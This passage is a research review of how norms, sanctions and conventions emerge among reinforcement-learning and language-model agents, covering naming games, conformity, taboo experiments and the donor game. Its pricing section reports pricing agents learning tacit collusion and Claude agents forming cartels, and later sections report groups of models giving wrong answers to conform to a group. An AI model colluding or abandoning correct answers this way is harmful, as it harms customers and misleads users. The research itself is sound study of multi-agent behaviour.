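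The beam also let agents exclude one another. When only one of twelve agents could fire, it learned to guard a territory and harvested sustainably inside it, while the others stripped the rest of the map. In another test, all the agents could fire, and walls divided the map into regions with one entrance each. The first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards for a long time. On a map with one especially fertile region, the others never caught up. The early advantage disappeared when the regions had more entrances or no walls.

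These agents solved the shortage without a norm. Nothing suggests that they aimed at those who had taken too much, and the apples recovered only because fewer agents were left to pick them. Firing also became a dilemma. Late in training, an agent that fired earned more than one that did not, whatever the others did, so in equilibrium everyone fires. The group would have earned most if seven of its members had not fired. Perolat and colleagues note that people who share a fishery can bargain, build consensus and appeal to officials, but their agents could not.

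### Who pays for punishment

A public goods game shows what a sanction has to achieve. Four players have 10 units each and can put any number of them into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6, and the players share it equally. Each unit returns 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4 to the player who gave it, who loses the other 0.6. Each player ends with 16 units if everyone gives everything, and with 10 if nobody gives. But if one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player ends with 22 and the others with 12.

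Suppose the others impose a fine f for each unit withheld, and do so with probability q. Giving pays if the expected fine is greater than the cost of giving:

q × f > 0.6

A fine of 1 per unit is enough if the others impose it more than 60% of the time, and a fine of 2 per unit is enough if they impose it more than 30% of the time.

Whoever imposes the fine may lose time or face revenge. Suppose that one punishment persuades the free rider to give all 10 units in the next round, so that each of the other three players gains 4. If punishing costs 2, the punisher still gains 2, but each player would rather leave it to someone else and gain the full 4. If it costs 5, a player who punishes alone for one round's benefit loses 1, although the three together would gain 12 before that cost. This is the second-order free-rider problem, which the fishing village also faced when it had to pay for a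 warden.

The group could punish those who fail to punish, but this too burdens whoever does it. Leibo and colleagues argue in their 2019 manifesto on autocurricula that social dilemmas have a "no-free lunch" property, meaning that solving one creates another elsewhere.

Theorists have proposed several ways out, and the manifesto objects to each:

- Punishing may be much cheaper than cooperating. The objection is that this holds only where violations are easy to detect, as with the use of farmland.
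- Many members may punish together, so that no one bears much of the cost. But coordinating them is itself costly.
- A bad reputation in one activity may hurt an agent in others. But someone must keep track of reputations, and agents can try to inflate their own.

The manifesto lists as open questions whether the principle can be made formal and what experiment could refute it. Enforcement does seem to always require somebody to give something up, but the new dilemma can be much smaller than the old one. In the example above, the punisher gives up 2 and the other players gain 12. A threat that everyone believes also rarely has to be carried out.

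The manifesto also cites a 2018 experiment in which some agents learned to punish others for harvesting too much, though the designers had given those agents a dislike of unequal rewards.

### Why a pointless taboo can help

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, studied how agents learn to enforce and obey a rule. They supplied both the rule and a reward for enforcing it, setting aside the question of who would bear the burden of punishing. Eight agents at a time foraged among berries of 24 colours. Pink berries were poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps. By then an agent had eaten many other berries, so it could hardly tell which one had caused the harm.

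In some groups, eating pink berries was taboo. An agent that broke the taboo was marked with a colour that the others could see but it could not, and it stayed marked until another agent punished it. The payoffs were as follows:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Eating a berry | 4 |
| Eating a berry while poisoned | 1 |
| Punishing an unmarked agent | −20 for the punisher, −35 for the target |
| Punishing a marked agent | +15 for the punisher, −35 for the target |

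Even a justified punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points. The researchers compared groups with no taboo, groups with the taboo on pink berries, and groups with a second taboo on a harmless berry.

The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo. The group's total reward then rose, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. For part of the training, groups that also enforced the pointless taboo did better still. Köster and colleagues divided the training, about a billion steps, into ten periods. The advantage was clear in the fourth and fifth, even after they corrected for making ten comparisons.

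The agents learned their skills in a fixed order, which helps to explain the advantage. They first stopped punishing unmarked agents, then became good at punishing marked ones, and only then began to avoid taboo berries. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whatever that agent ate, but agents must learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. A second taboo produced more violators early on, which gave agents more practice in punishing them. Once punishment was quick and reliable, agents learned more easily to avoid pink berries.

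Differences between groups fit this account. Among the 15 groups with only the useful taboo, those that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later, with a correlation of −0.79. In the 15 groups with both taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which could be due to chance. The researchers also tested each agent alone in an otherwise empty room with either one berry or one marked agent. Agents trained with both taboos punished the marked agent sooner and avoided the pink berry more.

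The experiment favoured a pointless rule. Food was abundant, so agents lost little by giving up one harmless berry colour out of 24. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the agents a "hefty reward" for punishing and have not shown that punishment would evolve without it. The second-order free-rider problem could not arise, because agents gained from enforcing the rule.

### Silly rules as information

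In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield had already given a different reason why such rules might help. They call a rule silly if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, though such rules can matter a great deal to the people who keep them. Their example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend hours a day making arrows, which they keep warm in smoke, and they use only dark feathers. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. Others mocked the one man who made longer arrows with bright feathers.

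In the model, members of a group do not know how many of the others will punish a violation. When an important rule applies, a member gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not, so staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half of its members are punishers. Silly rules bring no such gain or loss, but each time one applies, members see whether the bystander would punish, so they can learn how common punishers are without risking much.

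The value of this information depends on how uncertain the members are. In one simulation, 60% of members were punishers, but the others held only weak beliefs about this share, equivalent to having seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. A single meeting with a non-punisher lowers such a member's estimate from 60% to 1.2 ÷ 3 = 40%, which makes leaving the group seem worthwhile. When silly rules governed nine in ten interactions, members soon gathered enough evidence to correct the error. About 75% of these groups survived the simulation, with an average of 50 of their original 100 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members.

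When only 40% of members were punishers, and leaving was the right choice, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. When members were already confident about one another, silly rules only reduced their payoffs, and larger reductions made groups collapse.

The two arguments are compatible but identify different benefits of silly rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that agents already know the rules and how to punish, and show that silly rules help them learn whether others will punish violations. Köster and colleagues show that silly rules give agents practice at punishing. An earlier version of their work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), described the benefit partly as making norms easier to read. The accounts also suggest different predictions. The benefit of practice should fade once everyone can punish well, which fits the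 berry experiment, where the advantage was clearest in the middle of training. Information about whether others will punish should become useful again whenever new members arrive or doubts about enforcement spread.

### Learning what the group punishes

In both of these models, the researchers chose the rules. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the content of the norm develop during training. Their agents could see every punishment in the group. Each agent trained a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish another agent's recent behaviour. The agent then received a bonus for punishing when the classifier predicted disapproval, and a penalty, usually twice as large, for punishing when it did not.

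In one game, the agents planted and ate red, green and blue berries. A colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so everyone gained if the group settled on one colour. But half the agents preferred red and half preferred green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. Each agent took on the colour it had last planted and turned grey after it had been eating, which made free riders easy to spot.

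Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour, and they earned more even after subtracting what they lost when punished. They punished about as often as ordinary learners, so the gain came from changing whom they punished. Small patterns in the agents' early, nearly random behaviour grew as each agent began to punish what the others seemed to punish. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred, so a norm that forms this way can be stable even when an available alternative would be better for every member.

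In a second game, agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents with public information. The classifier also had to stop learning early in training; otherwise, the group's earnings rose quickly and then declined. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that once a behaviour has disappeared, the classifier gets no new examples of it and may stop classifying it as something the group punishes, so the behaviour can return.

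In this experiment, the content of the norm emerged during training, but the motive to enforce it was built in. Here and in the berry experiment with the taboos, the program also changed violators' colour, which made them easy to detect. Leibo and colleagues concede that enforcement is easiest under this condition. Training took hundreds of millions of steps in small grid worlds where the agents could not talk. The experiments show that norms can form through trial and error if punishment is rewarded, but not how often agents would develop the motive to punish without help.

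### Norms that harm outsiders

A norm that solves a group's dilemma can do so at other people's expense. Suppose two sellers earn 10 each per round when both charge a high price and 6 each when both charge a low one. A seller that undercuts the other earns 16 for one round. If the rival never reacts, undercutting pays. Now suppose the rival responds with two rounds of low prices before going back to the high one. The undercutter gains 6 at once and then loses 4 in each of the next two rounds. With a discount of 0.9 per round, these losses are worth

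4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.81 = 6.84

which is more than 6, so undercutting no longer pays. For the sellers, keeping the price high is cooperation and the price war is the sanction. With only two of them, neither can leave the punishing to someone else. Their customers pay for the arrangement.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that simple pricing algorithms can learn this pattern. The algorithms used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Each learned only from its own profit, and they could not communicate. They reached prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other cut too, before both gradually returned to high prices. This reaction is evidence that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts, because algorithms can also end up with high prices by failing to discover that undercutting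 is profitable.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes two practical objections to this earlier work, that such algorithms often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. A real company might therefore lose a lot of money before its algorithm learned to collude, and a rival could then take advantage of it.

Language models avoid much of this because they can set prices from written instructions without practising in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents based on these models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level in markets with few sellers, without being told to collude. One cause was concern about price wars, which can lead an agent to keep its price high before any rival has punished it for cutting prices. The latest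 version of the paper, from August 2026, extends the results to auctions.

Language model agents can also avoid competing without a price war. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents acting as firms chose how much of each of several products to sell, and they divided the market between them. Collusion can be more open when agents can talk to one another, as with the Claude models that formed cartels in Vending Bench Arena.

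It is less certain that these high prices are an emergent norm. Language models are trained on text about price wars and cartels, so an agent's expectation of retaliation may come from that text rather than from interacting with its rivals. Fish and colleagues also found that seemingly harmless phrases in the instructions substantially affected how far prices rose. A company could therefore raise its prices unintentionally, which complicates any rule against collusion.

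## How language model groups settle on a convention

Researchers study conventions by giving groups of language models choices that mean almost nothing, such as letters of the alphabet. This differs from pricing, where a seller has a reason to prefer a high price before it meets any rival.

### The naming game

The usual experiment is the naming game, which goes back to work by Luc Steels in the 1990s. A group has to agree on one name for one object. The name carries no information about the world, unlike a signal in Lewis's signalling game. In the standard theoretical version, every agent keeps a list of names, which is empty at first, and the following steps repeat:

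1. The program picks two agents at random, a speaker and a hearer.
2. The speaker sends a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer has that name too, both agents delete all their other names.
4. If not, the hearer adds the name to its list.

Suppose the speaker has "bex" and "dap", and the hearer has "dap" and "mip". If the speaker sends "dap", both keep only that name. If it sends "bex", the hearer adds it and has three names. The lists grow at first as new names spread. But a name that many agents hold succeeds more often, and each success removes the other names from both agents' lists, so one name eventually takes over. No agent ever sees the whole group. If the agents have no preferences, every name is equally likely to win.

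### Language models as players

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents picked a name at the same time from a fixed set of letters. Each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the letters in random order and included a record of the agent's last five meetings. The record showed what the agent chose, what its partner chose and what the agent scored. The prompt instructed the agent to maximise its own points in a game against "Player 2". It did not mention a group, or that the partner kept changing.

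Most tests used 24 copies of one model, which chose from ten letters. The models, from 2023 and 2024, were Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In early meetings, agents mostly failed to match. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, and then one quickly took over. Llama 2 groups took longer to agree than groups of the other three models, which shared a letter by round 15. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

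### A bias that single agents did not show

The letters did not win equally often. Part of the reason is simple. When Llama 3 agents could use the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A before they had any memories, and their groups settled on A. The bias is harder to explain when the agents had only Q and M to choose from:

| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
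| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

The groups favoured M even though none of the first-choice figures differs significantly from an even split. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. The evidence is weakest for Claude, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would split 26 to 14 or more unevenly about 8% of the time.

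The researchers traced the bias in Llama 3.1 by recording its choices after different histories. After one success, an agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time. After one failure, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. Agents treated the two letters almost equally until the third meeting, when the bias appeared. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. An unbiased model would have chosen Q 85% of the time after the opposite history, but Llama 3.1 did so only 45% of the time. Agents therefore chose M more than half the time after either history, so more of them succeeded with M and kept it.

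The collective bias towards M was already present in a single model's responses to certain histories, and the group produced those histories. The test that found single agents unbiased did not reveal this because it used only an empty memory. A developer could find the bias by testing a single model, but would need to know which histories to try. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, does not seem to be the cause, because a version of Llama 3.1 without it also developed a bias.

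Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) tested single models in this way in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can have 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word with each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run with the models themselves. They tested four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B) on eleven pairs of words with social meanings.

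Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one where they had none, and sometimes reversed one. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Given "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".

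The outcome was more predictable in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won in 60% of groups of three, 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100 and every group of 1,000. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance averages out as the group grows, leaving the model's slight preference for one word to decide it. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For two pairs of words, large groups of Llama agents often failed to agree at all.

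### How many agents can overturn a convention

To test how firmly a convention holds, Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with records of successful meetings in which both agents played the same letter, using one letter for the whole group. They then added committed agents that always played the other letter. The critical mass is the smallest number of committed agents that gets the rest to switch to their letter. Percentages in the table are relative to the size of the group.

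| Model | Group size | Needed to replace M | Needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

With fewer committed agents than this, the group stayed in a mixed state. A 2018 laboratory experiment with people found a critical mass of about 25%, and theoretical estimates range from 10% to 40%. The thresholds for language models varied more widely. The figures are only roughly comparable across models. The Llama 3 groups were larger, their agents remembered three meetings instead of five, and the researchers ran each test only three times. For the other models, the committed agents had to succeed within 30 rounds, and a smaller number might have succeeded with more time.

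The zero for Llama 3.1 means that a group in which everyone used Q moved to M without any committed agents. The group moved even though everyone playing Q is an equilibrium of this game, because an agent that changes alone loses points. The payoffs therefore do not show which conventions will last, and neither does how often a convention forms. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 both settled on M in all 40 groups, but a Llama 3 group that started on Q stayed there until a committed agent arrived.

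### Following the majority

Agents in the naming game know only about their own meetings. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) instead let every agent see what all the others had chosen. *Science Advances* published the work in 2026.

Half the agents start with one letter and half with another. The program repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents with their current letters, and asks which letter it wants to support. The agents have no memory, earn no reward, and receive no instruction to agree. Because they gain nothing by matching, the experiment is a study of conformity more than of convention in Lewis's sense.

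Let m be the lead of the first letter, which is the number of agents supporting it minus the number supporting the other, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is an even split. The probability that an agent chooses the first letter closely followed this law:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that passes through 0 and levels off at −1 and 1. If β (beta), the majority force, is 0, the agent in effect tosses a coin, and if β is large, the agent almost always joins the majority. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others. The formula fitted nine of the ten language models tested. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes went against small majorities.

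Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first letter, so m is 0.2 and the majority is 60%. With β = 1.5, the next agent joins the majority with a probability of 65%, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.8 the probability is 58%, so it tends to shrink. The group settles where these choices reproduce the existing lead:

m = tanh(βm)

With β = 0.8, the only solution is m = 0, and the group stays divided. With β = 1.5, an even split is unstable, and the group moves to m = 0.86 or m = −0.86, with about 93% of agents on one side. When the lead m is small, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so the lead shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1.

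Complete agreement requires a stronger force. Even when all the others agree, an agent chooses the other letter with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents will contain about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number falls to one when

β = ½ ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. The force needed is about 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. But for most models, the measured force became weaker as the group grew. A model's limit is the size at which its falling force meets the rising requirement. De Marzo and colleagues put the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. Beyond the limit, the time needed to agree grows exponentially with the number of agents. When the researchers started with 150 Llama 3 agents and divided them by opinion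 each time they failed to agree, they broke into smaller groups that held together.

Models with higher scores on a test of general knowledge had higher limits. De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can keep up about 200 stable relationships. The comparison is loose because, as ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* (2026) points out, people coordinate through relationships, language, institutions and shared goals, while these agents saw only a list of choices.

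The limits also depend on the experiment. Llama 3 70B had a limit of about 30 in this one, but 200 copies of it agreed in the naming game, where the agents had memories and earned points for matching. This fits De Marzo's remark in Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026) that goals or rewards should make coordination easier. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so the limits describe older models.

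### Agreement on a bad position

Following the majority is harmless when the options are meaningless letters. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with 100 pairs of opposing opinions, most of them political or social, and nine newer models. The law needed one more term, h, for the model's own bias towards the first opinion:

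P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. A group of 50 that starts evenly split moves to the opinion the model favours. But if about 36 or more agents start with the other opinion, the pull of the majority is stronger than the bias, and the group usually settles with about 94% of agents on the side the model disfavours. It can become trapped in this way if β is above 1 and the bias is weaker than

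√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 this comes to about 0.27, so with a bias of 0.3 the group would return to the favoured opinion from any starting point.

By this measure, a group could become trapped on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. The researchers tested this by starting groups at 95% support for the disfavoured opinion, and the formula correctly predicted which pairs groups would stay trapped on and which they would recover on.

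Temporarily adding stubborn agents, which always support one option, can have the same effect as a lopsided start. In one experiment, 50 Gemma agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, the group always moved to the first. When 35 stubborn agents that supported the second joined, the group switched, and it did not switch back after they left, even though the agents had no memory. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present. For some pairs, stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of the group were enough for a permanent change. Since each agent responds to the majority it sees, a few agents that post often could have as much influence as a larger number.

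De Marzo and colleagues conclude that testing models one at a time cannot guarantee that a group of them will be safe. The experiment supports this, with some qualifications. The groups did not drift into the disfavoured opinion from an even start, but only when pushed by the researchers' choice of starting point or by the stubborn agents. "Misaligned" here means opposed to the side the group would otherwise choose. Many of the pairs are contested political questions, and a few are as trivial as tea or coffee, so the 60% does not measure how often a group would do harm. The models also answered with little or no step-by-step reasoning and did not have to act on the opinions they stated.

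Language models can also abandon a correct answer to conform to a group. Dolan describes a related experiment in which models judged simple images, for example by finding which line matched another in length. They were always right when tested alone, but began to give wrong answers when told that a group had chosen those answers. They conformed more to groups of "scientists" or "judges" than to groups of "kids" or "chatbots".

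### Do the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg made two objections to how the naming game findings were interpreted. The first was that the simulation's code included the rule from step 3 of the game, which removes an agent's other names after a match and so automatically makes later matches on the same name more likely. Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that the rule is a standard part of the game and applies equally to all names, so it cannot explain why M wins more often than Q. The 2026 study by Flint and colleagues provides a better answer, because its simulations did not remove names after a match. A new meeting only replaced the oldest one in an agent's memory, and most groups still agreed.

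The second objection was data leakage, meaning that the models might only be reproducing published results from their training text. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, including some from the original study, and asked each ten times what it recognised. Most identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted that all the players would end up making the same choice.

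Flint Ashery and colleagues also asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. In a game against one player, a model should keep the first letter that works. But if every agent in a population did this, one pair could settle on Q and another on M, and the group would never agree. The groups did agree, so the agents must have done something other than follow the advice they gave when asked. The reply also notes that recognising a game does not prove that a model uses this knowledge when it plays.

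This is a good argument against a memorised script, but not against leakage in general. Suppose agents repeat their letter after a match and copy their partner after a mismatch, as Llama 3.1 nearly always did after its first meeting. When an agent playing Q meets one playing M, both switch, and the number of agents on each letter stays the same, so agreement must come from how the models use longer histories. They might favour the letter they have met most often, and they could have learned that habit from text too.

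The reply also argues from the committed minorities that a model which simply repeated the winning choice would never give it up. This is weaker evidence, because copying a partner makes sense once matches start to fail, and researchers had published work on critical mass before these models were trained. Collective bias is harder to explain by leakage. Nothing in the literature on coordination games implies that Qwen groups should settle on "her" and GPT-4o groups on "his", or that Llama 3.1 should abandon Q. Flint and colleagues add that the standard naming game can only strengthen a preference agents already have, whereas their groups also created and reversed preferences. The models' preferences may still come partly from word associations in their training text, but learning those associations is different from memorising the result of the experiment.

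Leakage could explain why the agents coordinate well, while interaction explains how a particular choice spreads and why it can differ from what single agents prefer. To separate the two effects, Barrie and Törnberg call for a game that no model has seen, or strict control over the training data. They doubt that disguising the names would be enough, since a model could still recognise the game's structure.

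The most direct test would be to train two models in the same way, but remove all text about conventions and coordination games from the training data of one. If only the other model's groups agreed, leakage would be the better explanation. If both models' groups agreed, groups would not need knowledge from such text to form a convention. An easier test would change the rules so that the familiar advice to repeat a successful letter fails. For example, all agents could play in numbered rounds, and a match could earn points only if both agents had changed letters since the previous round. A group could still form a convention, such as Q in odd rounds and M in even ones.

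## How behaviour passes from agent to agent and across generations

In the naming game, the agents that reached a convention stayed in the population until the end. For a habit to become culture, newcomers must learn it from agents that already have it.

### Variation, transmission and selection

Cultures change in some of the same ways as species. In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue that AI now affects variation, transmission and selection, three ingredients of this process.

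Variation means that members of a population behave differently. Language models vary because they generate words partly at random, and reinforcement learning adds variety through trial and error. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days.

Transmission is learning from others, usually with some loss. A language model can learn from text in its prompt or from training data.

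Selection means that some behaviours spread more than others. People select when they rate a model's answers during training or choose one model over another for its price or usefulness.

A culture can also change without selection. A rare habit may vanish because no agent happens to copy it, or every learner may alter what it receives in the same direction, shifting the whole population even though no version did better than another. If an experiment only tracks behaviour over the generations, researchers cannot distinguish these changes from selection.

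### The cumulative culture loop

An autocurriculum can go round in circles if learners forget. Leibo and colleagues propose that human inventions built on one another through what they call the cumulative culture loop:

1. A growing population competes for limited resources.
2. The competition pushes people to find new ways of doing things.
3. People are good at learning from one another, so a useful invention spreads and helps more of them survive.
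4. The population grows again, until its environment can support no more people.

A group can't improve an invention it has lost, and larger populations are less likely to lose one. Suppose only one villager in each generation knows a certain knot, and each has a 10% chance of dying without teaching it. The knot then has a 35% chance of lasting ten generations (0.9¹⁰). If three villagers know it, and the number returns to three whenever at least one of them teaches it, the chance is 99%.

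The loop is a hypothesis about human evolution. In 2019, Leibo and colleagues listed creating such a loop in software as an open question.

### Agents that learn to copy

The loop depends on agents that can learn from one another. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained agents to do this in a simulated landscape with several coloured spheres. An agent earned one point for each sphere it entered in the right order and lost one for a mistake. The agent had to discover the order, which changed every episode. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in 12. A scripted expert with access to the right order was present some of the time, but the agent earned nothing for copying the expert.

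The researchers measured cultural transmission as

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

where E is the expert's score. The other terms are the agent's scores when the expert stays throughout (A_full), leaves halfway (A_half) or never appears (A_solo). Suppose the expert scores 20 and the agent scores 0 alone. An agent that can only follow scores 20 with the expert there throughout and 10 if it leaves halfway, so CT is 0.75. An agent that remembers the route scores 20 both times, so CT is 1.

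In a small, empty world, agents first learned to follow the expert and then to remember its route. Later, CT fell back towards 0 because the agents had learned to work out the order by experiment, and they ended up more efficient than the expert. Copying was a necessary step, since agents that trained without an expert learned only to avoid the spheres.

Bhoopchand and colleagues removed the other training conditions one at a time:

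- Without memory, agents scored nothing.
- Agents also scored nothing without an extra training objective, which was to predict the expert's position. They treated the expert as background noise.
- If the expert never left during training, agents did not learn to continue alone.
- In large worlds with obstacles and rough ground, training also had to begin with easy worlds and make them harder as the agents improved.

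The trained agents could learn a new route in a new world without further changes to their weights. A route through the spheres worked in either direction, but in 1,000 trials every circuit the agents completed went in the same direction as the expert's. They kept scoring well long after the expert left. They also repeated a wrong route if the expert showed them one, because they had met only good experts in training. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest adding unreliable experts to training so that agents learn whom to copy.

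The copying was emergent in that nobody rewarded it, but the designers had trained the agents to watch the expert. The experiment also covers only one act of transmission, with no later generation to learn the route.

### The donor game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied ten generations of language model agents. Each group had 12 copies of one model. Every agent wrote a short strategy for itself and started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the program paired the agents, and the donor in each pair decided how much to give. The recipient gained twice that amount. Agents alternated between the two roles and never met the same partner twice.

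Suppose a donor with 74 units gives 30 to a recipient with 56, and the recipient receives double the gift. The donor keeps 44 and the recipient now has 56 + 60 = 116, so their total rises from 130 to 160. The donor will never get its 30 back from this recipient. Giving benefits the donor only if other agents later treat it better for having given, a mechanism known as indirect reciprocity.

Donors could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round, how much that earlier partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. In theory, a rule of helping only those with a good record can resist free riders if

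q × b > c

where q is the chance of knowing the recipient's record, b is the benefit of a gift and c is its cost. Here b is twice c, so donors need to know the record more than half the time. Knowing about earlier partners helps too. A recipient that gave nothing may be selfish, or may have refused to help a selfish partner, and only that partner's record shows which.

After the last round, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then adapted those strategies to write their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each model, then repeated it with an option to punish, which let a donor spend some of its units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's.

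| Model | Change in average donation per generation, best run | Encounters with punishment, when allowed | Effect of the punishment option on final resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.35% | 0.06% | Increase |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +1.23% | 14.29% | Large decrease |
| GPT-4o | −1.65% | 1.65% | Little change |

Without punishment, only Claude's groups became richer on average over the generations, and only in three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation must start above some threshold, though five runs are too few to establish one. GPT-4o's groups became slightly poorer in every run. Several Gemini groups improved for a while and then collapsed.

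Claude punished so rarely that the fines themselves can hardly explain the increase. The threat of fines may have been enough, or the mention of punishment in the prompt may have changed how the agents played. Results varied so much between runs that chance could also have contributed.

The strategies became more elaborate over the generations. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to open with a gift of 40%. One in the tenth opened with 62% and weighted the three earlier donations at 76%, 19% and 5%. It also planned to give more in the "final 14% of rounds", but agents did not know how long the game would last, so some of the inherited detail was useless. The longer donation history did matter, since Claude's groups cooperated less when donors could see only one round back.

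### Selection or a bias in copying

New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may therefore have had a bias in how it revised strategies, which would change donations over the generations even if survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes did not test this.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, included such a test in a different experiment. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions and differed only in their standing instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten copy of a profitable agent's instructions. The agents had no memory and never learned how they earned money or whether they were doing well.

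One market fined agents for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. Another charged agents for every token, or fragment of text, they wrote. Accuracy there fell from 37% to 10%, although the market neither rewarded nor penalised it, because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. In a third condition, the program removed and copied agents at random, and accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. That rise could be due to chance, but if it is real, rewriting alone could account for about half of the gain in the first market. The fall in the second market is clearer evidence of selection because accuracy moved in the opposite direction when agents were copied at random.

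### Newer models in other games

The donor game used models from 2024, and later experiments do not support a fixed ranking of companies. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four newer models write strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then simulated populations in which successful types of strategy spread. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four, whereas its predecessor GPT-4o had come last in the donor game. The games differ, so the model may not be the only reason for the change.

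*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users of AI assistants. Each user chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to act either selfishly or for the group. Users then tended to copy the choices of others who had earned more. The table shows the group's total earnings after 2,000 generations, on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

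| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common pot | 65% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster, which needs half the group to contribute | 57% | 23% |
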